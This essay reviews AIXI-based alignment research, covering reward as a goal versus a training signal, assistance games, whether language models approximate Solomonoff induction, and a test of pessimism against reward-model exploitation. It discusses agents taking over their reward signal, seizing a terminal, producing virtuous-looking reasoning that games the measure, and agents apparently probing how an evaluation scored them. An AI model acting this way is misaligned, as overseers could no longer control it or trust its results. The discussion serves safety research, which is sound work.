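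The plan depends on the belief that agents that keep learning over long periods will converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. AIXI Labs acknowledges that this claim needs to be more rigorous. For example, it is unclear how limits on computation and model size affect an agent's preference for simple explanations, or how agents reason about themselves as they improve. Wyeth provisionally holds the more modest view that AIXI is the simplest model rich enough to contain the problems of aligning a superintelligence. This could be true even if no trained system ever behaved much like AIXI.

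A proof about a cautious agent wouldn't apply to a neural version of that agent. Wyeth says in the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety* that statements about AIXI will hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best. He therefore hopes to transfer guarantees that don't depend on the exact size of constants. The safety guarantee for Golden Handcuffs doesn't obviously qualify, because the imagined penalty it needs grows exponentially with an unknown constant.

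One commenter on the AIXI Labs announcement suggested a system in which a language model would propose actions and write reward programs, and a planner would search through possible futures, as the 2011 approximation of AIXI did. AIXI Labs had already considered much the same idea, under the name MC-AIXI-LLM. Such a system would plan explicitly, so it would test the theory more directly than an ordinary language model would, but the results might not apply to models that only learn a policy.

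### Reward as a training signal or a goal

AIXI pursues reward by definition, but Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't generally produce agents that pursue reward. The essay concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the environment. Turner accepts that AIXI would take over its reward signal, but denies that AIXI is the limit of any real system trained with reinforcement learning.

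In these methods, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it. Suppose people press a reward button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin. At those moments the robot is probably processing information about rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and put it away. If the robot later learns about the button, it has no obvious reason to press it. Pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, so less rubbish would end up in the bin. A realistic agent keeps its utility function for the same reason.

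One objection is that training selects for policies that get high reward. Turner replies that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If a robot gets a reward for reaching a goal that is the only red object around, a policy that seeks red objects scores as well as one that seeks reward. Similarly, evolution selected animals for reproductive success without producing animals that consciously aim at it.

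Language models weaken one part of Turner's argument. A robot that starts with no knowledge can't think about reward early in training, so training can't strengthen such thoughts. But a language model has already been trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner added in 2025 that he hadn't understood this when he wrote the essay, and that the question is empirical.

Wyeth's reply to Turner, in the same discussion, is that models may not receive rewards as they run today but soon will. Companies want systems that keep learning during tasks that last for weeks, and these would probably update many times along the way. A competent system could infer from the updates how well it was doing, and developers might simply tell it the score. Wyeth then asks whether the system would care about this score, and describes three ways in which it might not:

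1. The move from training to deployment might change how rewards work, so that the system's old aim no longer made sense.
2. The system might reflect on its situation as it became more intelligent, and stop caring about reward.
3. It might have preferred some substitute for reward all along, which matched reward until circumstances changed.

Wyeth has become less worried about the last two, partly after discussions with Cohen. Training rewards a system for seeking reward across a huge range of tasks and through several changes in circumstances. Wyeth asks why a change that could switch the system's goal, such as a change of date, wouldn't also destroy its abilities.

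This is a good reply to the suggestion of an arbitrary switch, but it doesn't address Turner's example. "Seek red objects" is as simple a rule as "seek reward" and works equally well in training. When red objects and reward no longer coincide, a robot that follows the first rule would pursue red objects with its abilities intact. Varied training makes it harder for a substitute like this to match reward in every case, but doesn't guarantee that none will. Wyeth remains unsure whether this is a problem.

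Another commenter objects more broadly that AIXI theory ignores inner alignment, the question of whether a trained system's goal matches the objective it was trained on. The theory avoids this problem by assuming that designers can give the agent any utility function they like. Wyeth replies that malign priors could make AIXI behave as if it had the wrong goal. Cohen adds that researchers first described inner misalignment within the AIXI framework, though he doubts that it is likely in highly advanced agents. Wyeth acknowledges that AIXI is still trying to maximise reward, whereas nobody can be sure that a trained network is.

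If trained systems end up with goals other than maximising reward, they may not be safer. In *The hard core of alignment*, Wyeth points out that a model which has learned something stranger, but performs equally well, gives little reason for hope. Learning a different goal would also weaken safeguards such as short-sightedness, which rely on the agent maximising reward.

### Reward as a message from the developers

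A critic of the AIXI Labs announcement accepts that people can define a sequence of agents that converges to something like AIXI, but sees little reason to believe that popular training methods will produce such a sequence. In the problem that AIXI solves, reward is just the quantity to maximise. In practice, developers use rewards to communicate the behaviour they want to bring about, so training fails if the system learns to collect reward without behaving that way.

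On this view, the 2022 argument by Cohen, Hutter and Osborne is correct about the agents it describes but unsurprising. Those agents would take control of their reward even if it perfectly measured how good the world is, because nothing in their definition requires them to treat reward as information about that.

The critic thinks an assistance game, where the machine must infer a person's goal, is a better model of the task. Cohen and his co-authors argued that machines in such games might also take control of their own inputs. The critic replies that this argument combines an extremely capable learner with a very crude model of how people communicate. People know that everything they see reaches them through their eyes and brains, yet they still learn what others want.

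The critic argues that current practice already solves much of this problem. Developers use short episodes, whose results are relatively easy to judge, and keep the reward channel fairly secure. They also start from models pretrained on human text, whose behaviour may generalise predictably. The critic therefore concludes that developers will move to longer tasks only if rewards still convey what they want.

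Wyeth had already explained in *The hard core of alignment* why he doesn't expect assistance games to solve the problem. Designers would have to specify whom the machine should help and how that person departs from perfect rationality. If they define the person as whoever has access to a particular terminal, the machine may seize the terminal and serve itself. Wyeth doesn't expect judging a model's reasoning as well as its results to solve the problem either, because he thinks the combination would encourage reasoning that looks virtuous but exploits the measure of results.

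These replies show that assistance games are hard to specify, but they don't show that training will produce agents like AIXI. The critic would like AIXI Labs to study a sequence of agents that starts with short episodes and gets steadily better at assistance games, until one ignores the message as AIXI would. People could then examine the claim of convergence.

### Whether language models are approximate universal predictors

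The results about Golden Handcuffs and about staying close to a predicted human rely on how Solomonoff induction treats simple new events. If language models don't predict roughly this way, neither result applies directly to them.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, argue that Solomonoff induction is the right ideal for understanding general-purpose models. Suppose an unknown function takes a whole number from 0 to 18 and returns another in the same range. It has returned 4 for 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11. There are 19¹⁶ functions that fit these observations, and equal numbers of them return each possible answer for 0. Most people would expect the answer to be 0, but only a prior preference for some functions over others makes that the better guess. Past success alone can't justify the preference, because generalising from past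 problems to new ones is another learning problem of the same kind.

Their proposal is to favour short programs that have access to all the background information available to the predictor, which they call q. For a language model, q might include its training data. The resulting predictor, M^q, has a guarantee against any rival predictor p on any data x:

$$\mathrm{loss}(M^q,x)-\mathrm{loss}(p,x)\ \le\ I^q(p:x)+c$$

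Here I^q(p:x) is the amount of information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the background information q, and c is a constant. A rival can beat M^q by 100 bits only if its code already contains about 100 bits of such information. This makes the choice of universal machine less arbitrary, because q can include a description of any better machine available. However, the theorem covers only prediction, and AIXI with a dogmatic prior can act very badly even though it learns to predict its rewards well.

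The evidence that neural networks approach this ideal is preliminary. Ebtekar and colleagues cite a proof that, in wide networks, a disproportionately large share of the possible weight settings produce simple functions. A network chosen at random from those that fit the data is therefore likely to compute something simple. They also cite experiments that trained networks on data from random programs to imitate Solomonoff induction. It is still unclear whether networks favour all short programs in this way, and how ordinary training methods affect the preference.

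Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, take the opposite position. Their main argument concerns the quantity that language-model training minimises. If P is the distribution of the training data and Q is the model's distribution, the expected loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P}[-\log Q]=H(P)+\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$$

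The first term, the entropy of the data, is fixed. The second is the divergence between the data and the model, which is zero when the two match. If 0 follows the digits 0101 in nine out of ten training examples, the loss is lowest when the model gives 0 a probability of 0.9. The loss doesn't depend on the lengths of the programs that could have produced the digits.

Other researchers had argued that reducing this loss does approximate Solomonoff's prior. They combined a trained model with a coding scheme to form a family of programs, whose total weight is at most that of all programs. Zenil and colleagues accept the construction, but reply that a lower bound can rise without approaching the full total. The original argument must also assume that the bound is already close to the total.

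They also tested 26 versions of language models, with 0.8 to 35 billion parameters, on sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2. To have a standard they could compute, they listed 177,591 simple rules for generating such sequences and weighted each by the length of its description, which gave the simplest rules more than 100,000 times the weight of the most complex. For comparison, they used the Krichevsky–Trofimov code, an established method that predicts each digit from how often it has appeared so far and doesn't favour simple rules.

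A mixture that gives this code 10 per cent of its weight can never fall more than log₂ 10 (about 3.32) bits behind it, by the same bound as for Solomonoff induction. On each language model's worst 24-digit sequence, the best model was 4.5 bits behind the code, the median 36.5 and the worst 128. Zenil and colleagues extended the test to 256 digits for some of the models. Three settled at 7 to 13 bits behind, as a mixture would if it gave the code a smaller weight, but three others kept falling further behind.

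The test is useful because it makes an analogy measurable, but it doesn't rule out approximate Solomonoff induction. The 3.32-bit limit comes from a chosen weight of 10 per cent, and a universal predictor could give the code much less weight. The models that kept falling further behind are stronger evidence, although the test covered only 256 digits, so what would happen later is unknown. The researchers also had to ignore any probability that a model gave to anything other than the three digits, which was up to 83 per cent in one case. In some of their other comparisons, adding a space after each digit changed the results greatly. The models were also small by current standards. Zenil and colleagues treat frontier systems as a different case, because they regard those systems as no longer purely statistical language models.

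The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Zenil and colleagues allow that a network could learn a limited form of Solomonoff induction, and deny only that the training objective guarantees it. Ebtekar and colleagues agree that fitting data can't by itself explain generalisation, and look to the network's initial preferences for the explanation. Researchers still need to measure those preferences in large models, especially in the new situations that matter for safety.

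### Pessimism in a neural network

*From Curiosity to Caution* tests the kind of pessimism that AIXI researchers would like to use, though it takes the idea from ordinary reinforcement learning, not AIXI theory. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, wrote up to 512 answers to each question, and the system returned the one that a reward model scored highest. Generating more answers raises the chance that one of them will get a high score because of a flaw in the reward model.

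To detect unfamiliar answers, the researchers trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to ordinary answers. The second network's errors are small on answers similar to its training data and larger on unusual ones, so the researchers penalized each score by a multiple of the error. They trained this network only on the language model's answers to school mathematics questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best number of candidates and then at 512.

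| Questions | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 79.3 / 71.5 | 82.6 / 81.1 | 81.3 / 80.3 |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 11.5 / 8.5 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 13.6 / 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning (BigBench-Hard) | 17.3 / 1.7 | 18.5 / 11.0 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On school mathematics, the penalty prevented most of the decline. On the other two sets of questions, the system did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model evidently made the results worse when there were many answers to choose from.

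Accuracy depends on the kind of familiarity the second network measures. When it learned to predict a random network's responses instead of the reward model's, accuracy on school mathematics with 512 answers never rose above 74.9 per cent, compared with 81.0 for the main method. A more accurate second network didn't help either, because it could also predict the responses to unusual answers. The main method provably beats ordinary selection in a simplified setting with linear rewards, under strong assumptions.

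One example suggests that the penalty detects unfamiliar answers. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer about laundry first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The answer also ignored the required format, which probably helped make it unfamiliar. The penalty might have missed a wrong answer in the usual format.

The experiment shows that a measure of unfamiliarity that takes little compute to calculate can reduce exploitation of a flawed reward model, even on questions unlike those used to train it. The experiment doesn't test the cautious agents in the theorems. The language model wasn't learning to get reward, and the system only chose among finished answers, so it had no opportunity to take over its reward signal or cause lasting harm. It also had no mentor to ask when every answer was unfamiliar.

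### Evidence about what agents want

Evidence from agents that can act is harder to interpret. In August 2026 the evaluator METR reported that AI agents involved in a security incident in July seemed mainly to want to learn how an evaluation was scoring them. Cohen's argument predicts this kind of interest in where reward comes from, but an agent that only wanted to do the task well could have the same interest.

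Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that reliably chooses reward over completing its task when it can't have both. This suggests a clearer test, in which researchers give agents that choice in many settings without telling them to maximise reward. If the agents consistently chose reward, that would count against Turner's prediction and make the theorems about reward maximisers more relevant. Consistently choosing the task would suggest that they had learned some other goal, though not necessarily the one their developers intended.
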